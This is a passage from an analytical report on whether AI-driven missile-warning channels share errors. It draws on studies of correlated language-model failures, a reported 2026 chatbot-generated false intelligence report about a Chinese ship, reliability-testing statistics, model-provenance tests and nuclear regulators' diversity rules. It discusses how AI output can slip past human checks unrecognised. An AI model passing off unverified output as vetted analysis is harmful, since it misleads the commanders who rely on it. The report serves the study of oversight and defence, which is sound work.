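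This is weak evidence that people resist AI errors. The test had only a 23 percent chance of detecting an effect as large as the one it measured, and Spiro estimates that a reliable test would need about 500 questions. Few forecasters could have relied heavily on ChatGPT within about three months of its launch, and the models in the comparison were newer than the one they could have used. Metaculus forecasters are also unusually skilled. Their combined forecasts had about half the squared error of the best model's forecasts, so they had good reason to ignore it. A young analyst with only a few minutes to decide and no record of beating the tool might rely on it much more.

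Finally, Spiro compared the errors of people and models across five topics, such as economics and geopolitics. Before ChatGPT's release, people overestimated the chance of events in much the same topics as the models later did (a correlation of 0.87). After the release, this similarity disappeared, though the change was not statistically significant and one topic had only six later questions. Spiro suggests that the models learned human biases from human writing, but with only five topics this remains a hypothesis. If it is correct, an AI tool and an analyst could make the same mistake even if the analyst never consulted the tool, and the tool's agreement would be weaker confirmation than it seemed.

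### The false report about a Chinese ship

In spring 2026, during the American war with Iran, an intelligence report circulated across the US military. It claimed that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme. Lillis and Cohen (2026) first reported the episode for CNN on 18 September in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, citing four people familiar with it.

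The military prepared to intercept the ship, with armed personnel getting ready to board and military planes in the air, according to passages from a CNN article reproduced in Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026). Just before the planned operation, officials "dug deeper" into the report and found that a chatbot had misidentified the cargo. One source called the report "entirely false" and said it "almost started a war".

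*AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026) gives the most detailed account of the error. An analyst at Special Operations Command queried the chatbot using intelligence related to the ship's manifest. The chatbot reportedly combined public information with classified signals intelligence and produced the false conclusion. The analyst then used AI again to put these findings into the usual format for intelligence reports, which apparently made them look like conventional analysis.

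People caught the error by examining the intelligence behind the report. The account rests on anonymous sources. CNN did not name the officials or their office, and it could not determine what the ship was carrying. Schuler notes that the Pentagon did not respond to CNN, and The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) reports that US Central Command, which runs operations in the Middle East, did not immediately comment.

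This error occurred in intelligence rather than missile warning, and the military had far more time than a missile attack would allow. It still illustrates how a shared summary can mislead many people at once. However many officers read the report, every command that acted on it was relying on one analyst's conversation with a chatbot. Officers could trust the report without trusting AI, because its format gave them no obvious reason to suspect that AI had written it, so training against automation bias would not have helped them much.

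As in 1979 and 1980, the safeguard was access to evidence that had not passed through the faulty source. But the officials had to decide to look for it, and they did so only when the operation was about to begin. A false report that supported an infrared warning might get less scrutiny, because it would seem to confirm what officers already had reason to believe.

### Language models on Pentagon networks

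The Pentagon gets its most capable language models from a few companies. In summer 2025 it signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. In December 2025 it launched GenAI.mil, a platform that began with Google's Gemini. *“Entirely False” Cargo Identification*, a newsletter article by Brittiney V (2026), reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced in January 2026 that xAI's Grok would join Google's model on Pentagon networks. It also says he planned to give more than three million personnel access to leading models, at every level of classification.

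The range of AI suppliers can change suddenly. The Wall Street Journal's *U.S. Strikes in Middle East Use Anthropic, Hours After Trump Ban* (2026) reports that American forces used Anthropic's tools in an attack on Iran within hours of President Trump declaring an end to federal use of them. Removing a supplier leaves analysts fewer models to compare, and the strikes suggest that military commands can't replace a model immediately.

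Schuler describes AI use across the military and intelligence agencies as decentralised, with different organisations using different systems and no single standard for verifying AI output. That could provide some diversity, but the newsletter quotes a former senior official who told CNN that the internal tools are mostly copies of commercial ones. Two commands could therefore use tools with different names that run on the same model.

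Every combatant command has the Maven Smart System, according to a Carnegie Endowment interview with the writer of a book about it. The system, built by the company Palantir, combines data from many sources on one map and helps to identify targets. The combatant commands include Strategic Command and Northern Command, whose commander also leads NORAD. The interview does not show that either command uses Maven, or a language model connected to it, to assess missile warnings.

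A tool's reputation could also discourage dissent. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) warned that too much confidence in AI could lead decision-makers to converge on its output, and that an intelligence analyst might hesitate to challenge a system that others thought all-knowing. An analyst at one command who doubted the tool might take its use at the other commands as further evidence that its output was correct.

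### Human control of the launch decision

American officials have repeatedly promised that people will control nuclear weapons. The Biden administration's 2022 Nuclear Posture Review committed the United States to keeping a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and carrying out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. In October 2024, General Anthony Cotton, then head of Strategic Command, said that AI would improve decision-making but must never make the decisions. The following month, presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Congress included a similar principle in the defence act for fiscal 2025.

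Hegseth's January 2026 strategy puts more emphasis on speed. According to Schuler's summary, it aims for an "AI-first" military, with AI supporting decisions from campaign planning to the execution of strikes. The Pentagon's AI principles require its systems to be traceable, reliable and governable, and its personnel to exercise appropriate judgement. As Schuler describes them, neither the strategy's aims nor these principles require the reports that reach a commander to come from independent sources.

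The 2022 review goes further than most of these statements because its promise of human control covers the information a president receives as well as the decision itself. The United States could keep that promise even if every assessment that reached the president depended on one model, because an officer who reads an AI summary and passes it on is still a human in the loop. In 1983, Petrov could compare the satellites' report with his own expectations of an attack. An officer whose understanding of the situation came from the same model as the warning would have less to compare it with.

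## Can testing show that channels fail independently?

Testing can rarely show that two channels fail independently. The evidence would have to be an absence of joint errors, and when errors are rare, establishing that absence takes far more cases than a warning system produces. A few joint errors, however, are enough to reveal strong dependence.

Engineers can test for independence by running both channels on the same events, recording whether each one is right, and comparing the number of joint errors with the number expected from the two error rates if the channels fail independently. The records have to be paired event by event. *Source-Resolved Collective Cognition in Robotics* gives an example in which two sensors' main errors point in perpendicular directions and so look unrelated, yet are 90 percent correlated. Ghanem argues that engineers must measure independence on the actual pair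 and can't infer it from an organisation chart.

*Execution-Anchored Hallucination Calibration Reranking for Verilog Code Generation* (2026) reports how often two AI checkers failed together. Each tried to pick a correct circuit design from several candidates, one by running tests and the other by reasoning about the written requirement. Both chose a wrong design in 16.1 percent of cases, compared with the 9.4 percent expected if their errors were independent. Both relied on the same requirement, so a vague one could mislead both.

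Part of that excess arose because some circuits were hard for both checkers, as in Eckhardt and Lee's model. On one difficult type of circuit, both were wrong in 25.8 percent of cases, about 1.4 times the roughly 18 percent expected from their error rates on that type. For all the circuits together, joint errors were 1.7 times as frequent as expected.

### Why checking every pair is not enough

If two channels' error rates and the correlation between their errors are known, we can calculate how often both are wrong at once, but with three or more channels, knowing every error rate and pairwise correlation is not enough to calculate how often all of them are wrong at once.

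Suppose channels A and B fail independently, each half the time, and a third channel, C, fails or works depending on whether A and B match. The four rows in the table are equally likely.

| A | B | C, if it fails when A and B match | C, if it fails when A and B differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works | Works | Fails | Works |
| Works | Fails | Works | Fails |
| Fails | Works | Works | Fails |
| Fails | Fails | Fails | Works |

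Suppose channels A and B fail independently, each half the time. If a third channel, C, fails when A and B match and works when they differ, all three fail together a quarter of the time. If C instead fails when they differ and works when they match, the three never fail together. Three fully independent channels would fail together one eighth of the time. In all three cases, every pair of channels is independent. For example, if A has failed, C is still as likely to work as to fail. An engineer who measured only pairwise correlations would therefore find zero in each case.

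The uncertainty is larger when errors are rare. If three channels each err once in 1,000 cases and every pair is independent, all three could be wrong together anywhere from never to once in a million cases. The highest rate occurs if the third channel errs every time the other two do. If the three channels were fully independent, they would all be wrong together once in a billion cases.

Pairwise tests still set an upper limit on how often three channels fail together, because all three can't be wrong at once more often than any two of them are. But these tests can't show how much extra protection comes from a third channel, such as analysts who review the satellite and radar reports.

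### A study of 67 language models

In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) gave 330 mathematics problems to 67 language models from 21 providers to measure how often they all fail at once. All 67 were wrong on 17 problems, or 5.2 percent. Chen also fitted a statistical model to the correlation between every pair of language models, and it predicted that all 67 would be wrong on only 2.3 percent of the problems.

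Because the count is only seventeen, the 95 percent confidence interval for the true rate is wide, from 3.0 to 8.1 percent. Even the lower end is above the predicted 2.3 percent, so chance is unlikely to explain the whole gap. The size of the gap is much less certain, because the true rate could be about 1.3 to 3.5 times the prediction. The prediction is also imperfect because the measured correlations were not consistent with one another. The adjustment that made them consistent lowered their average from 0.78 to 0.74, which probably widened the gap.

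Chen attributes the gap to problems that every model gets wrong, a pattern that pairwise correlations can't fully represent. But the gap is only about nine problems, so nine errors in the answer key could also explain it.

A programming test is less open to this objection, because Chen certified its 63 problems with reference solutions. All 18 models failed on the same five problems, or 7.9 percent, with a confidence interval from 2.6 to 17.6 percent. That was 1.7 to 3.1 times the predicted rate, depending on the statistical model, but it rests on an even smaller count.

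The gap also depended on the size of the group. A prediction from correlation is exact for two models, but in a simpler version of the statistical model, the observed rate rose gradually to about 2.5 times the prediction as the group grew to 67. A warning system has only a few channels, so the gap there would probably be much smaller, although the coin example shows that it might not be.

An earlier version of Chen's work greatly overstated the gap, at about 32 times, because it used the ordinary correlation between right and wrong answers, which averaged 0.53. That correlation belongs in the joint error formula for two channels. Chen's statistical model requires the correlation between the hidden, continuous scores assumed to lie behind those answers, which averaged 0.78.

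The test format also affected how often all the models failed together. On each of 130 multiple-choice science questions, at least one of 52 models answered correctly. When Chen removed the answer options from 79 such questions, there were 10 that every model tested got wrong. With options to choose from, at least one model in a large group is likely to guess correctly. A missile detector that can only report "attack" or "no attack" may also be right by luck, so a good test would record whether it identified the object correctly.

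### Looking for shared errors without an answer key

These tests require someone to know the right answer. A warning centre may never learn what caused a particular track, in which case engineers can't count errors directly.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, found a way to prove some shared errors without an answer key. They gave 15 language models pairs of opposite claims, such as that 61 is smaller than 72 and that 61 is larger than 72. A model that accepts both claims has accepted the false one, so two models that both do this share an error. Counting these shared contradictions gives a guaranteed minimum for the rate of shared errors.

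The method misses cases in which both models accept the false claim and reject the true one, because those answers are consistent. After a correction for the models' tendency to answer yes, contradictions revealed between 30 and 78 percent of the shared errors, depending on the dataset. Gorbett and colleagues also proved that, without further assumptions, the only guaranteed upper limit on shared errors is the rate at which the models agree. Engineers without an answer key can therefore prove that two models share some errors, but not that they share few.

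This method would suit AI tools that answer written questions about a warning. It wouldn't help test a detector that gives each track a single label, because one label can't contain a contradiction.

Gorbett and colleagues also trained simple classifiers to read each model's judgement from its internal activity instead of its written answer. Both classifiers in a pair accepted 9.1 percent of false claims, compared with 13.3 percent for pairs of written answers. The rate was lower because the classifiers were more accurate. Their errors were at least as correlated as those in the written answers.

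Pairing models from different families reduced the average correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 with one type of classifier, but the rate of shared errors fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 percent. With the other type, the rate of shared errors rose from 8.4 to 8.9 percent. The rate for individual pairs ranged from 0.5 to 29 percent, so a buyer would learn much more from testing the actual pair than from checking that the models came from different families.

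The researchers also trained a program to flag claims that both models had wrongly accepted. On familiar data, it ranked a shared error above a correct agreement 82 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. On unfamiliar datasets, its score fell to about 64 percent, and for some pairs it did worse than guessing. Missile warning would be closer to the unfamiliar case, because nobody has labelled data from a large nuclear attack.

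Agreement between two programs is especially weak evidence when they share a definition. *Independent Verification Paths Are Not Independent* (Rovai, 2026) describes a project that compared two public satellite catalogues and counted seven kinds of discrepancy with two separate programs. The programs agreed on all seven counts, but three were wrong. The most overstated count was 932, while a later check of each object's history gave 220. Both programs had imported the same mistaken interpretation of the catalogue's status codes.

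Rovai then had three Claude models write a second program to check the count, and in most trials asked for an independent one. Of 75 attempts, 72 reproduced the wrong figure, including 29 of the 30 in which the prompt contained the catalogue's definitions. This result comes from one project and one family of models, but a shared threat library could have the same effect on two missile detectors. A test that only checked whether the detectors agreed would not reveal a mistake in the library.

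### The rule of three

After n independent test cases without a failure, engineers can be 95 percent confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n. This is called the rule of three. It works because, if the true rate is p, the chance of passing all n cases is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5 percent when p is about 3/n.

A large test may therefore establish less than it seems to. In the study of the false-track filter for infrared satellites, the filter discarded no real events among more than 100,000 real and false tracks. Sodders does not give the number of real tracks. If the study had the operational ratio of 1,200 false tracks for every real one, it would have contained about 83 real tracks. Even if the filter lost none of them, its true miss rate could be as high as about 3.6 percent, or one real launch in 28. If half the tracks were real, the limit would be 0.006 percent. These limits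 would not apply if the developers had adjusted the filter on those same tracks until it stopped losing real events.

The table shows the results of the same reasoning for two warning channels, assuming that each errs once in 1,000 cases. The calculation uses the 6,500 potential events a month that Sodders reports.

| Aim of the test | Cases needed | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| Reveal a correlation of 0.1 between false alarms | About 30,000 | Under 5 months |
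| Show that joint false alarms occur in fewer than one in a million cases | 3 million false tracks without a joint error | About 38 years |
| Show that joint misses occur in fewer than one in a million cases | 3 million real launches without a joint error | About 46,000 years |

Channels whose errors have a correlation of 0.1 would err together about once in 10,000 cases, so 30,000 cases would have a 95 percent chance of including at least one joint error. Independent channels would have only a 3 percent chance of producing one in the same number of cases, so even a single joint error would be strong evidence of dependence. The time in the last row is so long because only a real launch can produce a miss, and the reported ratio implies only five or six real events a month.

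The 38-year estimate is optimistic. It holds only if both channels observe every event, but many false infrared tracks come from sources that give a radar nothing to detect. Those cases are poor evidence about an unfamiliar rocket, which both sensors would detect. Repeated glints from the same kind of cloud are also not independent cases. The software would also have to stay the same for 38 years, because an update could introduce a new shared fault.

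One in a million is not a very strict target, because at 6,500 events a month it would allow a joint false alarm about every 13 years. To show that joint false alarms happen less than once a century, a country would need about 300 years without one.

### The classic argument against testing for rare failures

Butler and Finelli (1993) argued in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that testing cannot feasibly measure the reliability of computers on which lives depend. Such a computer might need a failure probability of one in a billion over a ten-hour mission. Engineers testing one computer that just met this target would wait more than a million years on average for a single failure, or 114 years if they ran 10,000 copies at once.

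Repairing faults as they appear doesn't solve the problem. Butler and Finelli extrapolated from six experimental programs and estimated that finding the last fault necessary to reach the target would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years, depending on the program.

Butler and Finelli point out that using redundant software does not remove the need for such long tests. If engineers could assume that three versions fail independently, they could measure each version's moderate failure rate and calculate the very low rate at which the versions fail together. But they would first have to justify that assumption, which again requires measuring extremely rare events.

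In Butler and Finelli's example, each version fails once in 100,000 hours, so two independent versions would fail together once in 10 billion hours. If the true figure were once in 10 million hours, a test lasting 100 years would still have more than a 90 percent chance of finding no joint failure. Engineers might then conclude that the versions were independent and underestimate the rate of joint failure by a factor of 1,000. Butler and Finelli write that when testing extremely reliable software for independence, "negative results are possible, but never positive results".

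Littlewood and Strigini, who later helped review the mathematics of redundant software, reached a similar conclusion in 1993. They used Bayesian statistics, which combines test results with earlier beliefs. If engineers begin with almost no information about a system and it runs for ten years without failing, it has only about a 50% chance of running for another ten. They accepted that other evidence, such as the quality of the engineering, could strengthen a claim of reliability, but not enough to establish extremely low failure rates.

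Missile warning differs from flight control, where a computer may process ten inputs a second. Butler and Finelli accepted that testing could establish very low failure rates in a system that receives few inputs, if engineers could test it much faster than it operates. They expected few real systems to qualify, because slower systems usually need more computing time per input and someone must check whether each answer is correct.

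If a simulated missile event took a tenth of a second to process, three million of them would take about three and a half days, so computing time might be a minor obstacle for missile warning. Obtaining three million realistic events with known answers would be the hard part.

### Bayesian methods, stress tests and fault injection

Ashmore (2014) is less pessimistic about measuring reliability. In *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, written at Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, he argues that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case. This is compatible with Butler and Finelli's argument, which concerns extremely low failure rates. Ashmore also warns that merely following a standard can cause engineers to miss opportunities to reduce risk.

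Bayesian methods let engineers combine test results with other evidence. Suppose that, before testing, an engineer thinks there is a 10 percent chance that two channels share a fault that misleads both once in 10,000 cases. After 30,000 cases without a joint error, that chance falls to about 0.6 percent. If the suspected fault would mislead both only once in a million cases, the same test lowers the chance only from 10 to 9.7 percent, because a fault that rare would probably not appear in 30,000 cases even if it existed.

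The result also depends on the engineer's starting assumptions. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, address this by calculating the worst result across a collection of possible assumptions. This protects against one overoptimistic assumption, but engineers still have to decide which assumptions to include.

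Stress tests concentrate on difficult cases. In the earlier example, one scene in 1,000 was hard, and both channels were wrong together on a quarter of those. A test would need about 12,000 randomly chosen scenes for a 95 percent chance of finding a joint error, but only 11 if every scene were hard. However, it is difficult to know which scenes are hard, and passing a stress test shows little about hard scenes that nobody thought to include.

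Engineers can also test one channel on the cases that another gets wrong. If a satellite channel errs once in 1,000 cases and a radar channel is right on all 3,000 satellite errors in a test, engineers can be 95 percent confident that the joint error rate is below about one in a million. But collecting 3,000 errors from normal operation would take about three million cases. To save time, engineers would have to cause the errors deliberately, and these may differ from natural ones.

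Engineers can cause errors through fault injection, deliberately introducing a fault and observing the effects. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (Possenti, Cianca and colleagues, 2026) provides 94 programs that corrupt recorded data from self-driving cars: 41 for cameras, 27 for lidar and 26 for radar. The faults include damaged lenses, fog, false radar echoes and delayed data. Users can choose the severity of many faults, and the software labels every corrupted frame.

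The toolkit of Possenti and colleagues handles each sensor's data separately, so someone testing for common-mode failures would have to coordinate the faults across sensors. For example, an engineer could shift the timestamps of the infrared and radar data together and check whether both channels reported the same false track. The toolkit also covers software faults only inside the sensors, not mistakes by the AI that interprets their data, so it would not test for an error that two detectors had learned from the same library.

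Fault injection is most useful for tracing which channels depend on a shared component. NORAD in effect did this on 6 June 1980, when it recreated the configuration behind the previous false alarm. False warnings then appeared at three command posts. A planned test on a separate copy of the system could reveal a shared component without alarming bomber crews, but it would not show how often the fault occurs in normal operation.

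Self-driving cars present a similar testing problem. Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues (2025) reviewed proposed methods for reducing the amount of road testing in *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk*. Several showed promise, but all had missing steps or other substantial weaknesses, and none could fully replace testing on real roads. Missile warning has no equivalent of road testing for a mass attack.

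### Tests that share the simulator's blind spots

Engineers usually test a model on data that was not used to train it. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) calls it essential that test data be both separate from and independent of the development data. New examples from the training simulator are separate but not independent, because they are generated from the same threat library and assumptions about physics.

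In the invented space launch, both detectors mistook a solid-fuel space rocket for a submarine-launched missile because their shared library contained no rocket like it. A test of three million events generated from that library would also have lacked such a rocket, so both detectors could have passed every case. The rule of three would then have put their joint error rate below one in a million, but that figure would have been valid only for the kinds of events in the library.

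A separate team could build test events from different intelligence, without access to the training library. Joint errors on those events could reveal a gap the original developers missed. The two teams might still overlook the same kind of rocket, as Knight and Leveson's students overlooked the same facts about geometry. Recordings of real launches would avoid some of the simulator's mistakes, but they cover only rockets that have already flown.

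## Can inspection show independence, and can it be designed in?

Inspection can reveal components that two warning channels share, including some that testing would miss, but it can't prove that the channels' errors are independent. Designers can remove many shared components, but separate teams may still make the same mistake, as students did in Knight and Leveson's experiment. Keeping channels apart can also make each less accurate.

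No government has published an audit of this kind for missile warning. The methods come from software security, publicly available AI models and civil nuclear power.

### An audit step by step

An auditor would begin by listing everything that shapes each channel's output: its training data, labels, simulator, starting weights, code, suppliers and update route. The list has to go beyond the main contractors because competing companies may use the same subcontractor, as SpaceX and York did for their laser terminals.

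The auditor would then mark every overlap and choose a test for each. The table gives an example for an invented pair of channels.

| Component | Infrared channel | Radar channel | Overlap | Possible test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threat library | Library 1 | Library 1 | Yes | Run both channels on events from another team's library |
| Simulator | Simulator A | Simulator B | Only through the library | Compare both simulators with recordings of real launches |
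| Labels | Human analysts | The infrared channel's classifications | Yes | Have analysts relabel a sample of radar tracks |
| Starting weights | Public image model | None, trained from scratch | None declared | Check the declaration with a model-descent test |
| Timing code | Company X | Company X | Yes | Shift both sets of timestamps and look for matching false tracks |
| Update route | Server 1, same day | Server 1, same day | Yes | Send a harmless marked update and see which systems receive it |

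The auditor should first test for gaps in the shared threat library, because such a gap would give officers two convincing reports of the same false attack. A shared power supply matters much less, because officers will notice at once if both channels lose power.

Ghanem's checklist for software security includes two less obvious kinds of sharing. Two systems may check their results by the same method or against the same source of truth, such as one threat library. Ghanem also points out that IEEE 1012, a widely used verification standard, defines independence as technical, managerial and financial separation. Two organisations can meet all three conditions while using models adapted from the same base.

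Shorthill and colleagues group reactor control components by shared input, functional requirement or design. A warning detector could likewise share data with one channel and code with another, so an auditor who assigned each component to only one group would miss some connections.

### Component inventories

Much of this information could come from an AI bill of materials, a machine-readable inventory of what went into a model. *Building an Open AIBOM Standard in the Wild* (2025) describes one format, released in April 2024, with fields for a model's version, architecture, data sources, training configuration and known limitations. If every supplier completed such an inventory, software could find many of the overlaps.

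Inventories of public models are far from complete. In *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026) generated inventories for 97,940 models on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. The average inventory scored 54 out of 100 for completeness. Only 39 percent listed any datasets. Almost all had a description, but just 0.22 percent had one with meaningful content.

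Several fields were empty in every inventory, including the one for information about training, which may be partly due to the program that generated the inventories. Military contracts could also require much better records than volunteers provide. But even a complete inventory would contain only what the supplier had declared. Erfan and colleagues describe newer tools that create and sign an inventory during training, which would make the record harder to alter later.

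### Testing whether one model descends from another

An auditor can check some declarations by examining the models. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that compares two models' weights, the numbers adjusted during training. A neural network contains many small processing units, and their order doesn't affect its output. Training normally starts from random weights, so two models with separate starts should have similar units in the same positions only by chance. The test pairs each unit in one model with the most similar unit in the other, then checks whether the paired units are in the same positions.

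Zhu and colleagues tried this method on 21 language models with the same architecture. It identified all 69 related pairs among the 210 possible pairs, including pairs in which one model had extensive further training. They also built a second version for models with different architectures, and it can identify which layers one model took from another.

However, Zhu and colleagues count two models as independent if their random starting weights were chosen independently, even if both trained on the same data or one learned from the other's outputs. Two missile detectors could therefore pass their test and still share every gap in a threat library.

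Other weight-based tests also work well on known cases. *Training Leaves Traces* (2026) reports scores of 0.995, 0.996 and 0.336 for three models derived from Llama 2, while seven independently trained models all scored below 0.00005. In *modelDNA*, Bin Adil and Aamir (2026) compared 15 models with eight possible parents. Their tool found the right parent in all 13 cases where there was one and raised no false alarms in the 107 unrelated pairs.

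These samples are small. By the same reasoning as the rule of three, a tool that found 13 parents out of 13 could still miss as many as one in five. Bin Adil and Aamir also set their thresholds to avoid false accusations, which meant missing some real relationships. An auditor of warning channels would want the opposite trade-off, because a false suspicion leads to some extra investigation, while a missed common ancestor could leave a shared flaw in place.

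If a company won't release its weights, an auditor can examine the model's answers instead. Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, sent random prompts to two models, counted how often both began their answers in the same way, and compared the result with that for unrelated models. Across more than 600 models, 90 to 95 percent of the relationships the test reported were real, and it found 80 to 90 percent of those that existed.

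Some of its false positives could be useful in a warning audit. Nikolić and colleagues note that models trained on similar data may behave alike even if neither descends from the other. Flagging such a pair is a mistake when a company is trying to prove that someone copied its model, but an auditor looking for correlated errors would want to know about the similarity.

A model's origin is harder to trace after heavy changes. *Fingerprints Run in the Family* (2026) reports that a test for image generators usually linked lightly adapted models to their base model but rarely linked those heavily fine-tuned for a new style. Nikolić and colleagues did not test their method against developers who deliberately hide a model's origin.

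None of these studies used infrared or radar detectors. The tests would be most useful for the language models that analysts consult, since two military tools with different names may run on the same commercial model. They would be much less useful for small detectors that engineers train from scratch, which are more likely to share training data than an underlying model.

### How nuclear regulators handle common-cause failure

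Civil nuclear power has the best-developed rules for this problem. In early 1969 the US Atomic Energy Commission asked reactor manufacturers to examine their designs for common-mode failures. Its successor, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), now has its reviewers use the guidance in *Branch Technical Position 7-19* (2024) to assess digital control systems.

The NRC's approach avoids having to estimate how often digital systems fail together, which it considers impossible with traditional design analysis. Applicants instead assume that a common-cause failure has happened and work out what the plant would do. They have to meet four requirements:

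1. Assess whether the plant has enough diversity and enough layers of defence.
2. Analyse each common-cause failure that could plausibly occur, using realistic assumptions, a risk assessment or both.
3. Show that the plant can prevent or withstand the failure, or that it adds little risk. Otherwise, they must provide a diverse backup.
4. Give operators displays and manual controls that are unlikely to fail for the same reason as the digital system.

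An applicant can also rule out a common-cause failure by showing that the system contains enough diversity. Each part must be able to do the job alone. The parts must not share a power supply, memory or communications module whose failure could stop the system from doing its job. They also must not share engineering or maintenance tools whose failure could affect them all. In missile warning, an equivalent rule on tools would probably cover a common simulator or training program.

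Testing can replace diversity only for very simple systems, because the NRC wants tests of every possible combination and sequence of inputs. No image detector could meet that standard. Even for images of ten by ten pixels with 256 brightness levels, the number of possible inputs has 241 digits.

### How much diversity is enough?

That question was the starting point for NRC's *Diversity Strategies for Nuclear Power Plant Instrumentation and Control Systems* (2010), which Oak Ridge National Laboratory prepared with NRC staff. They studied practice in aviation, space, chemical plants, railways and foreign reactors, and sorted it into three strategies:

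- **Strategy A** combines fundamentally different technologies, such as analogue and digital equipment.
- **Strategy B** combines different kinds of digital technology, such as a general-purpose processor and a chip whose circuits engineers configure for one task.
- **Strategy C** combines different designs within one technology, such as two makes of processor.

In missile warning, pairing a trained detector with a fixed-rule program would roughly correspond to Strategy A. Pairing two neural networks with different architectures would be closer to Strategy C. The comparison is only suggestive, because the strategies concern equipment and conventional software rather than training data.

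The 2010 study also gave engineers a method for scoring the diversity of a proposed design and comparing it with established practice. In 2024 the NRC wrote that this method "has not been benchmarked" and should not be the sole reason for accepting a design. Nuclear regulators still have no validated way to score diversity after decades of work, and a score for warning channels would be based on even less experience.

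Diversity is the main defence against common-cause failure in digital controls, but it requires engineers to test and maintain two designs instead of one, and connections between the designs can introduce new faults. Since 2023, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has let applicants use a risk assessment to argue that they don't need a diverse automatic backup.

### Where the comparison with reactors breaks down

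The "either" rule is acceptable for a reactor's protection systems because operators can usually make the reactor safe by shutting it down and keeping it cool. Missile warning has no output that is always safe, because a false alarm and a missed attack could both be disastrous. The closest equivalent to a safe shutdown would be a nuclear force that could survive an attack, so that leaders could wait for more evidence. Such a force depends on weapons and policy, and changing the warning software would not provide it.

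The two fields also differ in how people detect an unnecessary action. The NRC notes that when a reactor system starts without cause, instruments on the equipment normally show it. Operators may have no such sign that a missile track is false until the predicted time of impact has passed.

A reactor's owner has to convince a separate regulator, but in American missile warning the organisations that buy, operate and certify the system all belong to the Department of Defense.

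### Who could carry out an audit?

Strategic Command already controls changes to the warning system. According to Hayes, one of its offices certified infrared satellite data for strategic and theatre warning under the 2011 instruction. Another, the Missile Warning Functional Manager's Office, controlled the system's design and procedures, and review boards helped it prevent uncoordinated changes.

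These boards would be well placed to check whether a proposed change creates a new overlap between channels. It is unclear whether they do, or whether the same arrangements still exist. The functional manager's office also had to advocate for new warning capabilities, so it might not be the best judge of whether one of them weakened the system.

The Pentagon's testing office, DOT&E, is more independent of the programmes it examines, and it has reported problems with the simulations used to assess missile defence. It could ask for event-by-event records of both channels' errors, which an ordinary test of each channel's accuracy would not supply. But a test office normally evaluates one programme at a time, so it could miss errors that programmes share.

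A broader option is a fail-safe review, a periodic independent examination of how well a country guards against accidental, mistaken or unauthorised nuclear use. In the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* (2026), Isabelle Williams urges every nuclear-armed state to conduct reviews that account for AI. She argues that AI may undermine assumptions behind earlier reviews, including that systems behave largely as designed and that engineers can test them adequately. She also warns that many nuclear officials don't understand advanced AI and that its developers generally don't understand nuclear operations. An audit team would need both kinds of expertise.

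In the defence act for fiscal 2022, Congress required an independent review of the safety, security and reliability of American nuclear weapons, their command system and the missile-warning system. No public findings show whether the reviewers considered shared software or training data.

The fiscal 2025 act made it US policy that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards. It mentions the functioning of weapons, the validation of orders and human action in carrying out a president's decision, but not the independence of warning channels.

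### Secrecy, trade secrets and frequent updates

Secrecy makes an audit harder but doesn't rule one out. Auditors would need access to both the infrared and the radar programmes, which few people may have. They would also have good reason to keep their findings secret, because an enemy could use a list of shared weaknesses to deceive both channels at once. The public might therefore learn only that a review had taken place.

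Auditors could compare some data without seeing it. *Operationalising Artificial Intelligence Bills of Materials (AIBOMs) for Verifiable AI Provenance* (2026) recommends that inventories in sensitive fields identify datasets and link them cryptographically to the model, without including the data themselves. One way to do this is to use a hash, a short code calculated from a file. If two suppliers' threat libraries have the same hash, the libraries are almost certainly identical. But changing a single character changes the hash, so different hashes would not show that two libraries came from different intelligence.

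Trade secrets are a larger obstacle for commercial base models, whose developers may refuse to disclose their training data. The Pentagon can require disclosure in its contracts, as DIU partly did when it asked companies bidding to supply its fusion software to document their models and training data. If a company refuses, auditors would have to rely on tests of the model's outputs.

Frequent updates may be the hardest of these problems. If an audit takes six months and a supplier updates its model every month, its findings will apply to software that is several versions old. Auditors could reduce the work by comparing inventories automatically before each update and repeating only the tests that a change affects. Operators might still have to install an urgent security fix before the auditors finished.

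### Designing for independence

The most direct way to design in independence is to keep a separate verdict for each type of sensor, even if a fusion model runs alongside. Officers also need a way to see the sensor data without going through the software that raised the alarm, as they could in 1979 and 1980. The NRC's rule on separate displays gives reactor operators a similar check.

One channel could use fixed rules instead of trained models. Engineers can read such a program and see why it reported a missile, and it can't inherit a flaw from a base model or mislabelled training data. It can still contain its programmers' mistakes. In the invented space launch, a rule that reported any object on course to hit the country would have raised the same false alarm as the trained detectors until the rocket's final motor fired.

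Using separate data and teams addresses that kind of mistake more directly, but good data are scarce. If two teams each receive half of the recorded launches, both detectors will probably be less accurate. A reasonable compromise would be for the teams to share recordings of real launches but keep their simulators and threat libraries separate. The recordings show what happened, whereas a threat library contains judgements that two teams might make differently.

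Staggering updates is a cheaper way to reduce shared errors. If the two channels in the earlier example had received the faulty update on different days, they would have erred together about 18 times less often over the year. This works only if engineers find the fault in the first channel before they update the second. Until then, the second channel also lacks any improvements or security fixes in the update.

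### When accuracy outweighs independence

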